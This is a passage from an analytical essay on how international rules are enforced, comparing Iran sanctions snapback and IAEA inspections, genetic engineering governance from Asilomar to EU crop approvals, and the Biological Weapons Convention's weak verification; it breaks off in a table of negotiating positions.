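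The withdrawal also damaged the voting rule, because an access decision still needed five votes and the four remaining Western members would have needed Russia or China. European companies left Iran to protect their business in the United States. Iran kept its enrichment within bounds for a year after the United States took away the reward for doing so, then passed the limits one by one, reaching 60 percent enrichment in April 2021. Supporters of the withdrawal can point out that inspectors later found uranium traces at places Iran had never declared, so it had not been fully honest, but those traces came from older work.

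In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the nuclear deal it had left. It argued, in a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change a right under the resolution. *Joint statement of Joint Commission of JCPOA* (2020) records the opposite view, at a meeting of Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Iran. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the American claim, and the Council's presidents declined to put a motion to the vote. The United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost no state applied them, so the strongest state gained nothing from a default rule that, on its own reading, favoured it.

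### Snapback in 2025

Under the clause that Washington had tried to use, a participant with a complaint was supposed to take it first to the Joint Commission and, if necessary, to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board. This stage took up to 35 days unless everyone agreed to extend it. The participant could then notify the Security Council. If no member proposed a motion within ten days to keep the sanctions relief, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted such a motion within 30 days of the notification, the old resolutions came back into force. Iran had stated in advance that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying.

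The resolution also had a second, opposite default. If nobody triggered snapback by 18 October 2025, the resolution would expire and the old sanctions would be gone for good. This gave Britain, France and Germany a reason to act before the deadline. They offered to extend it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. When that failed, they triggered snapback by notifying the Council on 28 August. Iran then signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on how inspections might resume, but the Europeans did not think it was enough.

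The Council voted on 19 September on whether to keep the relief, and a week later on a Russian and Chinese draft to prolong it. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, lists Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan as the four supporters on 19 September. The motion needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto. The key factor was that supporters of relief, rather than supporters of sanctions, had to find the required votes.

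France told the Council that it would fail in its responsibility if it dropped the issue while the danger was growing, according to the United Nations. Iran's Foreign Ministry replied that the Europeans had bypassed the deal's dispute process and had no more standing than the Americans had in 2020. That comparison is weak because the Europeans, unlike the Americans, had never left the deal. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because the deal required a state to describe its efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The Europeans answered that they had started that process in January 2020. No court or arbitrator had authority to decide who was right.

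Russia and China still deny that the sanctions exist. Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, which reports from the Iranian side, describes their position that snapback never took effect and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. China's ambassador also called American attacks the root of the crisis. France answered that the old resolutions had returned three weeks before the expiry date and that the UN secretary-general had acknowledged this, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

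Snapback revived the sanctions and a sanctions committee, but the Council has not agreed on a chair for the committee. The National reports that Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts. In September 2026 the two countries objected to a briefing on the committee's work, but the Council voted 11 to 2 to hold it. They could not veto the briefing because the vote was procedural. The majority still could not arrange for anyone to supervise the sanctions, and Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'* describes the committee as unable to do substantive work.

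After the vetoes that month, the American ambassador called for an independent panel outside the Council. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (The National, 2026) reports that he also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles. If that is right, UN monitoring requires the consent of a state that the monitors would investigate.

The threat of snapback may have helped to produce the Cairo agreement, but Iran treated that agreement as dead once the sanctions had returned. Their economic effect is hard to separate from that of American sanctions, which were already broader, and China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, did not recognise the restored ones. On this evidence, snapback was more useful as a threat than in operation, though the threat would soon have lost its force if Europe had never been willing to carry it out.

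### Inspections after the bombing

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials accuse the Board of helping to bring about the attack. The timing alone does not prove this, since an operation of that size takes months to plan, but the sequence has made cooperation with the Agency harder to defend inside Iran. Iran's parliament suspended cooperation within weeks.

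The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the Board put off its report three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026. Between the first and last delays, UN sanctions returned and the second war began. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) shows that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to follow. No inspections followed, and the Board made its report in September.

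Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the UN Security Council "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the American ambassador to the IAEA defended the referral as a message that safeguards are "not optional". Russia, China and Iran jointly said that it had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter. Iran's president has since offered to accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

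In November 2026 Grossi told the Board that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports a joint statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained. Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the Agency cannot demand access to sites under attack while refusing to condemn the attacks.

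Both sides can find support in the Agency's own report. In it, the Agency acknowledged that the strikes had created an unprecedented situation and suggested that Iran readmit inspectors in small steps, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Agency also said that a lack of cooperation kept it from ruling out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The bombing helps explain why inspectors are absent now, but not the unanswered questions about uranium traces, which are years older.

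Military force destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, which the votes had not shut down. But the Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60-percent uranium remains at one site, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and inspectors cannot check.

### Leadership with and without agreement

South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq in the 1990s and Iran in 2015 all changed course under pressure, and in each case the United States carried a large share of the burden. These cases fit the claim that leadership helps, but they are poor evidence that it is necessary, because Washington chose to pursue most of them. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious nuclear programmes, settled their rivalry around 1990 largely by themselves and set up a joint agency to inspect each other.

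Washington has also chosen to overlook some nuclear programmes. It stopped pressing Israel about its programme in 1969. Through the late 1980s, American presidents certified each year that Pakistan had no bomb, so that aid could continue to go to a partner in the war against the Soviets in Afghanistan. They stopped certifying this in 1990, after Soviet troops had left. Neither Israel nor Pakistan had joined the NPT, so neither broke it, but the United States, the leading state in the regime meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, gave that regime no help in either case.

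Two American decisions did more direct damage. The United States invaded Iraq after Iraq had given up its nuclear programme, and it withdrew sanctions relief from Iran while Iran was keeping within its enrichment limits. To enforce a rule, a leading state must convince the target both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will end it. The second is harder for a state that no one can hold to its word, however credible its threats. Iraq had spent years deceiving inspectors and Iran's limits were temporary, as American officials might reply, but neither fact gives the next target much reason to trust an offer.

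In the successful cases, the United States made an effort and no other great power protected the target. South Korea and Taiwan had no other protector, and the permanent members of the Security Council stood together against Iraq in 1991 and against Iran from 2006 to 2015. North Korea, by contrast, could trade with China and later Russia, and Iran can now trade with both. Unity has also failed at times. The Council's sanctions on North Korea were unanimous, but they came after it already had the bomb. Drezner's condition, agreement among the great powers, fits these cases better than the idea of a single leader, but agreement is plainly not enough to enforce rules on weapons.

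Deciding votes have mostly changed the legal position. The Board outvoted China in 1993 and both China and Russia from 2020, and snapback ended sanctions relief that both countries wanted to keep. None of those decisions brought lasting compliance. The law arguably still matters, because UN resolutions made it easier for the European Union to justify its oil embargo and for banks to refuse Iranian business. But Russia and China had voted for those resolutions.

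A vote without that backing can also lead the target state to restrict inspectors' access. When the Board censured Iran in June 2022, by 30 votes to 2, Iran removed 27 of the Agency's cameras. It responded to later resolutions by adding centrifuges. Governments that call such a vote have to weigh the value of a formal finding against the access the state can still withdraw.

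## How rules on genetic engineering are enforced

No international agency inspects the laboratories or crop fields where genetic engineering takes place, so there is no equivalent of the inspectors' cameras that Iran could remove in response to a hostile vote. The rules are enforced by those who already have power over the people doing the work, such as the agency that funds an experiment, the courts of the country where it takes place, or the officials who decide what may enter a market.

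### Research money

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a modified microbe might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee of leading scientists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the research, and they agreed that it could resume under restrictions. Vermeer reports that both academic and industrial laboratories had observed the pause, and that five Soviet scientists attended the meeting and joined the consensus.

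Nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored the pause, and nobody needed to. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. The rules that followed were meant to last and were enforced through funding.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar report into guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) explains that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of "physical containment", such as sealed cabinets, and of "biological containment", the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withdraw funding, but it is not a regulator and could not fine anyone. The first version bound only research that NIH supported, and other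 federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the scientists they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH later required any university that took its money for recombinant DNA work to apply the guidelines to all such work on its premises, whoever paid for it.

The threat of losing grants could also apply to work done abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. NIH had no authority in either country, but Cline lost several of his grants.

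Other countries copied the rules without pressure from Washington. Britain wrote its own code at about the same time and in 1978 required laboratories to notify the authorities of genetic engineering work. Most other governments with active laboratories adapted the American or the British version. These governments had few experts of their own, their scientists wanted to work with American colleagues, and the Americans had published their reasoning. NIH also attached conditions to the grants it gave abroad. Leading in this way took unusually little effort, since the United States had to write the rules for its own laboratories anyway and lost nothing when others used them.

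A company that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines. Bills in Congress to cover everyone failed in the late 1970s, though a few towns, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the guidelines into local law. NIH set up a voluntary scheme for industry, and the main firms followed it. They had good reason to, because an accident would have brought lawsuits and probably a much stricter law. The rules also became easier to obey, since NIH relaxed them repeatedly as the feared accidents failed to happen. Firms might not have cooperated as readily with a costly rule. Federal rules have never fully covered work done without federal money, and in May 2025 a White House order on dangerous research with germs directed officials to produce a plan for covering such work.

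### The edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The twins could pass the changes on to their own children. In 2015 scientists had called for a halt to such work until people could agree on whether it was safe and ethical. Several researchers knew about the experiment and did not stop it. The authorities learned of it at about the same time as the public, when a journalist found the trial's registration and He published videos about the twins.

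Chinese officials then quickly halted his research, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. He had broken the rules of the health and science ministries, but these carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. Since 2021, implanting an edited human embryo has itself been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

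No treaty body voted on the case and no foreign state threatened China, so the case is evidence that a government that wants to enforce the rules does not always need a leading state or a tie-breaker. The worldwide outcry probably influenced Beijing's decision, but nobody could have forced China to punish He if it had chosen to protect him. The punishment also came after the twins were born. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said that he wanted to edit embryos too. The Russian health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead, but this outcome also depended on one government's choice.

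An international rule would at least make clear what governments should enforce, but scientists disagree about what that should be. When some proposed a new worldwide moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists called it unhelpful. Later reports from the US National Academies and the World Health Organization set out conditions and forms of oversight but, as Vermeer reads them, did not recommend a moratorium. National laws still differ considerably, so a determined scientist could look for a country with looser rules.

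### Consent before the first shipment

The Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement in force since September 2003, makes importing countries responsible for enforcing its rules on living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds. Before the first shipment of an organism for release into the environment, the exporter must notify the importing government and describe the organism. That government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, refuse, or ask for more information or more time. It may refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain. If it misses the deadline, that does not count as consent.

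This procedure does not cover most of the trade. Shipments of maize and soybeans for food, animal feed or processing need no advance consent under the Protocol, though a country can still restrict them under its own law. The big exporters insisted on this exception. The United States negotiated alongside them and helped to shape the text, although it could not join the Protocol because it has never ratified the parent treaty on biodiversity.

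The compliance committee has 15 members, three from each of the UN's five regions. It can advise a government that is struggling to comply and help it draw up a plan, and the full meeting of member countries can issue a caution or publicise a breach. Neither can fine a country or cut off its trade. Governments have shown almost no willingness to use the committee against one another.

A weak committee and the absence of a superpower would cripple a nuclear agreement, but they matter less for rules on genetic engineering because each importing country can act alone at its own border, as ports did when they detained oil tankers. An American seed company needs permission from the country it sells to, whether or not the United States has joined the agreement. But a poor country may lack the laboratories to test a cargo, or may worry about offending a donor.

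Large importers can impose heavy costs this way on companies for what they do in other countries. In August 2006 American officials disclosed that traces of a modified rice that no regulator had approved for sale had got into the national crop. The EU demanded tests on American rice, exports fell, and in 2011 the rice's developer, Bayer, agreed to pay American farmers up to $750 million. From late 2013 China rejected American maize containing a variety that the Swiss firm Syngenta had sold in the United States before China approved it. Syngenta later settled with American farmers and grain companies for about $1.5 billion.

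### The dispute at the World Trade Organization

Trade law limits an importer's freedom to refuse modified crops. In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina, which together grew 80 percent of the world's modified crops, complained about Europe to the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*. They objected that the European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, had stopped approving new modified crops. They also challenged bans that six European countries had placed on products the EU had already approved.

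The Europeans denied that any moratorium existed, and nobody had formally adopted one. But according to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental law, a group of five member states, the European Commission or both had kept applications from reaching a decision. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, call the moratorium a political decision to stop approvals until a stricter system was in place.

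The panel reported on 29 September 2006 that the Europeans had applied a general moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). It found that both the moratorium and the handling of 24 of the 27 individual products had caused "undue delay", which breaks the WTO's rules on approval procedures, according to the US trade representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The national bans also broke the rules because they were not based on a proper risk assessment, although there was enough evidence for one.

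The victory was narrow. The panel rejected the complainants' other arguments against the moratorium, including that it lacked a scientific basis, because it considered a decision to delay a matter of procedure and not a safety measure. It did not rule on whether modified food is safe or whether Europe may require approval before sale. It also declined to count the Cartagena Protocol in Europe's favour because the complainants had not ratified it, so staying out of the Protocol helped the United States win the trade dispute.

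Little changed after the ruling. The EU had already passed stricter laws on approval, labelling and tracing in 2003 and had begun approving products again in May 2004, more than two years before the ruling. The national bans were harder to remove. In 2005 and again in 2009, the Commission asked member governments to make Austria lift its bans, and large majorities voted against the request. Canada settled with the EU in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, each in return for regular talks. The United States asked in January 2008 for permission to retaliate with tariffs, then suspended its request, and has never imposed them. It perhaps had little to gain, because Europe was already buying what American farmers most wanted to sell. EUbusiness' *GMOs in the EU* (2015), which reproduces a Commission briefing, puts imported soya at more than 60 percent of the vegetable protein that the EU's cattle need,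 most of it from countries where modified crops are widespread.

Mexico, which is weaker than the EU, gave way much faster. In December 2024 a panel under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada ruled against Mexico's restrictions on modified maize, and Mexico withdrew them within two months. It then wrote a ban on planting such maize into its constitution. Unlike the EU, Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States.

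Trade rulings have since become easier to escape. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing state can therefore keep the WTO from adopting a ruling by appealing it first.

### Two markets and two standards

Drezner's theory predicts rival standards when changing course would be difficult for both great markets, as it was here. By 2003 American farmers were planting modified seed on about 80 percent of their soybean land and 40 percent of their maize land, and European-style labelling would have meant keeping modified and unmodified grain separate at every stage from the field to the shop. European politicians faced voters who distrusted official assurances about food after mad cow disease. The two legal systems also had different starting points. The United States had decided in 1986 to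 regulate modified crops under its existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests, while the Europeans wrote special laws for anything made with genetic engineering.

Some countries also followed Europe's lead, as the theory predicts. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States complained in the WTO case that Europe's moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in modified products. Zambia refused American maize as food aid during a famine in 2002, partly out of concern for health and partly for fear of losing farm exports to Europe.

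These events fit Drezner's theory well, but he used modified crops as a case in his book, so he already knew what had happened up to about 2006. Later events are a fairer test. They support the theory's main point, since the United States won its case and the two standards still remained different for the next two decades. They give less support to its claim that effective rules require great-power agreement. There was no global rule, but each market enforced its own rules quite strictly, and exporters everywhere had to take them into account. In the Syngenta case, China also used its market in a way that Drezner expected only of the United States and the EU.

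### How the EU approves a modified crop

EU governments are as divided over modified crops as the EU and the United States are, but an EU procedure produces a decision anyway. The dates in the table are for the sale of one insect-resistant maize, MON 810, as food and feed, not for its planting. They come from the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2025).

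| Step | What happens | MON 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review | The EU's food safety agency assesses the risks | Bayer applied in October 2022; favourable opinion in January 2024 |
| First vote | National officials vote on a draft decision by the Commission | 26 April 2024: no opinion |
| Appeal committee | More senior national officials vote on it | 29 May 2024: no opinion |
| Final decision | The Commission may adopt its draft if neither side has won | 2 July 2024: approved |

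To approve the draft, at least 55 percent of member states (15 of 27) must vote for it, and those states must contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Rejecting the draft takes the same majority against it. If neither side has that majority, the result is "no opinion", and the draft goes to the appeal committee and then back to the Commission.

Approval and rejection both require a large majority, so a vote can easily end in neither. Four or more states that together have over 35 percent of the EU's population can block either result, and an abstention helps to block both. Germany, with almost a fifth of the EU's people, often abstains. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017), in *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement*, call abstention a softer form of approval, because it keeps opponents from the majority they need while letting the government say that it took no decision.

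Mühlböck and Tosun found that governments had never reached the required majority for or against an application. In the votes from 2004 to 2014, Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Luxembourg always voted no and Finland always voted yes, while many others changed their votes as public opinion shifted or a new party took over the ministry. The pattern still held in 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), all ten votes in the committee on modified food and feed ended in "no opinion", as did all ten in the appeal committee, and the Commission adopted all ten drafts.

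The voting rule alone cannot explain this. In the same year, the other committees on health and food safety gave 1,066 favourable opinions and always reached a result. Across all policy areas in 2023, only 31 of 2,039 votes ended in "no opinion", according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Governments therefore nearly always settle their differences before they vote, and the tie-breaker is not needed. It matters only when they are split on something their voters care about, and in those disputes it has decided every case that the Commission chose to close.

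It is also quick. MON 810 took 67 days from the first vote to the final decision. Another maize, NK603 × T25, took 63 days in 2026. The votes on 27 April and 2 June both ended in "no opinion", and the Commission renewed the authorisation on 29 June.

### Who takes the blame

Nine days after that renewal, the European Parliament voted 460 to 189 to object to it, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026). In *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), Parliament complains of a "persistent democratic deficit" and points out that the maize tolerates glufosinate, a weedkiller that the EU no longer allows its own farmers to use. Such objections do not bind the Commission, and Parliament had already passed 36 of them in its 2014–2019 term and 38 in the next.

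The Commission also dislikes its role. It says the law obliges it to decide on every application, so it has little choice but to approve a product after a favourable safety opinion. Parliament replies that current law allows the Commission to refuse whenever governments fail to support a product. The general rules on these committees give Parliament's reading some support, because they provide only that the Commission "may" adopt a draft after "no opinion". But a refusal without a scientific reason would expose the Commission to a lawsuit from the applicant.

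Jean-Claude Juncker promised to review the arrangement when he became the Commission's president in 2014, according to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit*. His first proposal would have let each country ban the use of approved genetically modified food and feed on its territory. Parliament rejected it in October 2015, largely because national bans would have brought border checks back into the single market.

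In 2017 the European Commission tried to change the voting rules instead, arguing in its explanation of the plan that governments should "assume their responsibilities". The appeal committee would ignore abstentions when it counted the majority, and the public would learn how each country had voted. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament objected in *Commission proposal would do little for accountability or public health* that this would only mask the dispute.

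A vote from the same year suggests that ignoring abstentions would often have changed nothing. Governments were deciding whether farmers could plant two kinds of maize, 1507 and Bt11. The campaign group GMWatch lists 13 countries against, eight in favour and seven abstaining. Without the abstainers, the opponents would have had 62 percent of the countries but only about 43 percent of the population, because Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom all voted in favour. Neither side would have had the majority it needed. Publishing the votes might have done more, since it would have made abstaining harder to explain at home. But Parliament and the member governments could not agree on the proposal, and in February 2025 the Commission announced its withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025).

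### Ways around the deadlock

Two other reforms succeeded, and neither changed the tie-breaker. Since 2015 a member state has been able to ban the planting of a modified crop even after the EU has approved it. The state may cite reasons such as land use or the effect on its farmers, but it may not contradict the EU's safety assessment. Within a year the Commission had excluded all or part of 19 member states from the area where farmers could plant MON 810. A government that fails to block an approval now loses much less, because it can still keep the crop out of its own fields. National bans are easier to apply to planting than to food, because food can move between countries after it is sold.

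The second reform deals with newer methods such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that the old law covered plants made this way. Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that member governments and Parliament agreed on a replacement in December 2025 and that it came into force on 16 July 2026, though most of it will apply only from July 2028.

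The new law sorts plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, except those that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide. Once officials have verified that a plant belongs in category 1, it is exempt from most of the rules on genetically modified organisms, so it won't need an authorisation that governments could deadlock over. All other plants are in category 2 and must go through the full procedure. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), member states may ban the planting of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

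This brings Europe closer to countries such as Argentina, which has exempted many gene-edited plants since 2015. European breeders wanted to compete, and supporters hoped for crops that cope better with drought and pests. No trade ruling required the change, and it was not the result of a bargain with Washington.

### A decider that courts can overrule

The Commission has been much more willing to approve modified crops for import than for planting. A company applied in 2001 to sell maize 1507 to European farmers, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. Governments then voted on it repeatedly without reaching a majority. CAP Reform explained that the rules would oblige the Commission to approve the crop in the end. The Commission never has, apparently because it expects a furious reaction. MON 810, which dates from 1998, remains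 the only modified crop that European farmers may plant.

When the Commission does decide, governments that dislike the decision still treat it as law, partly because they can challenge it in court. In 2010 the Commission approved a modified potato called Amflora. Hungary sued, and in 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not resubmitted its revised draft to the national officials. The courts can also penalize large states. In 2008 the EU's top court ordered France to pay 10 million euros for being years late in putting European rules on modified organisms into national law.

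EU governments accept unwelcome decisions because the same courts protect their exports and the same voting rules let them win on other subjects. A country that wanted to escape a single decision on maize would have to defy its own judges, who apply EU law, or leave the single market. The Security Council's snapback clause also settled a split between members, but Russia and China denied that the outcome was valid. Neither risked a court judgment or the loss of a market by doing so.

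## The ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors

Unlike the EU, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no courts or shared market to make its members comply. Even so, nearly every state has accepted its ban on germ weapons. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) counts 189 members and only eight states outside the treaty.

Great powers led the effort to ban biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, before any treaty required it. A British draft treaty from the same year would have had the UN secretary-general investigate complaints that a state had used such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union left this provision out of the text they agreed on in 1971, and complaints have gone to the Security Council ever since.

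### What a suspicious state can do

Article I of the Convention forbids members to make or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may hold a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine but not to develop a weapon. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers microbes that nobody has discovered yet. But an inspector would have to judge what the work was for. Baruch's plan for atomic energy avoided this problem by making any government-run plant a violation.

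Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem with the treaty. A suspicious state can question the other government directly or request a formal meeting open to all members. Members worked out the procedure for these meetings in 1986 and 1991. They can hear both sides at the meeting, but they reach conclusions only by consensus, so the accused state can block any conclusion.

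Article VI lets a member that finds another in breach complain to the Security Council. The complaint must include all possible evidence, which favours states with good intelligence services. The Council may then start an investigation, and members promise to cooperate with it. This takes nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member can block an investigation of itself or an ally. The treaty doesn't say what should happen to a state that investigators find in breach.

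### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official documents. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its work on biological weapons, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation it set up in 1973–74. By some estimates, the programme employed up to about 60,000 people at dozens of sites in the late 1980s.

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Washington accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but some American scientists found the Soviet story plausible, and no inspectors could investigate. In 1994 scientists published a study that traced the outbreak to a military site.

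Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors exposed the programme, which the Convention had no means of detecting. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990 but kept it from the public, apparently because they wanted his help with German unification and arms cuts. A leading state's concern for goodwill can protect its allies, and in this case it protected a rival.

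British and American experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. They left convinced that the programme was meant for war, though their hosts denied it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russia, admitted this and ordered the programme to stop. That year Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States and described the programme in detail. In September the three governments agreed to visit one another's sites. Western teams saw several civilian sites, but the talks stalled in the mid-1990s over Russia's military laboratories, which foreign inspectors have never entered.

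The United States also paid to dismantle a large weapons plant in Kazakhstan and to give former weapons scientists civilian work. It did much of what a leading state is supposed to do. With British help, it obtained an admission from a Russian government that wanted Western aid, but it couldn't get into the military laboratories. Neither the United States nor Britain took the case to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto. The US State Department still judges that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

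### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 possible ways to check compliance and concluded that some of them would strengthen the treaty. Negotiators then spent more than six years on a legally binding protocol. Their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a full draft in the spring of 2001.

The draft would have set up an organisation with its own inspectors. Governments would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random to check the declarations. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspect site, declared or not. The investigation would have gone ahead if a majority of those voting on the executive council approved, and no state would have had a veto.

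The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its delegate, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats, and that visits could reveal secrets of American biodefence and of drug companies. He also feared that it would weaken export controls, which some developing countries wanted to loosen. Visits can be both too weak to find weapons and too intrusive for business, because a cheat can move the evidence before inspectors arrive, while an honest company has no reason to hide its production methods beforehand. In December the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

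Dozens of governments had supported finishing the protocol. Others had doubts, but the American refusal meant they didn't have to defend them. China, Iran and Pakistan were among those that had resisted using Tóth's draft as the basis for the talks. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that critics thought would create loopholes. According to CBW Events, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who took part in the last stage of the negotiations, recalled that members were still far apart on many fundamental issues.

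CBW Events also argues that the group could have carried on without the United States, as several delegations wanted, if it had not needed consensus. The willing states could have signed a treaty of their own, as more than 120 governments did with landmines in 1997. They didn't, perhaps because they thought a protocol without the largest biotechnology industry was worth little, or because they wanted one less than they said. The talks never reached a final decision, so we can't tell from the record which other governments would have refused.

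### Russia's complaint of 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States had funded laboratories there under a programme to reduce biological threats. On 29 June Russia requested a formal meeting under Article V. Members had held only one before, an inconclusive meeting in 1997 about Cuba's accusation that the United States had spread insects to attack Cuban crops.

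The main talks took place in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, 90 states attended, fewer than half of those entitled to. Not counting the United States and Ukraine, 42 states rejected Russia's claims. Twelve took neither side, 25 left no record of a view, and eight, including China and Iran, supported Russia's use of the procedure or said that questions remained. Only Russia claimed that anyone had broken the treaty. The official report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) records that the members reached no consensus on the outcome.

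Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI. It proposed that the Security Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate, so the accuser and one of the accused would both have been investigators. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records two votes in favour (Russia and China), three against (the United States, Britain and France) and ten abstentions on 2 November.

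China said that the United States and Ukraine had left questions unanswered in Geneva. Mexico, Brazil and Ireland abstained because they thought Russia had not produced the evidence an investigation required. Mexico added that nobody could complete one in the 28 days proposed. Norway objected that the state making the complaint had also drafted the Council's response to it.

The draft resolution was seven votes short, so it would have failed even without the three Western votes against it. The Council rejected a poorly supported accusation, as a sensible procedure should. But even if Russia had persuaded all ten abstainers, the United States could have blocked the investigation alone. The vote also could not clear the accused, because no independent body had examined the laboratories. India and Brazil both called for a binding system of verification during the debate.

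The UN secretary-general can also investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons at the request of any UN member, without going through the Council. This procedure doesn't cover the development of weapons, so it would not have settled the dispute about Ukraine. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries called for a review of the procedure's rules, which date from 1989, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Rules that old may well need updating, but a review would also give governments that dislike independent investigations a chance to add conditions.

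### Four years of talks

In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention by looking at verification and designing two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help poorer members use biology peacefully. The group decides by consensus, so a single objection can block the final text, although Meyer, its current chairman, ignores amendments that only one delegation supports.

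The table shows some of the positions that four governments have taken, mostly as CBW Events reports them.

| Government | Supported | Resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A binding protocol; reports on military laboratories abroad | A special conference in 2025; annual meetings on matters of substance |
| Iran | A ban on attacks on peaceful biological sites | Closing points that other members regarded as settled |
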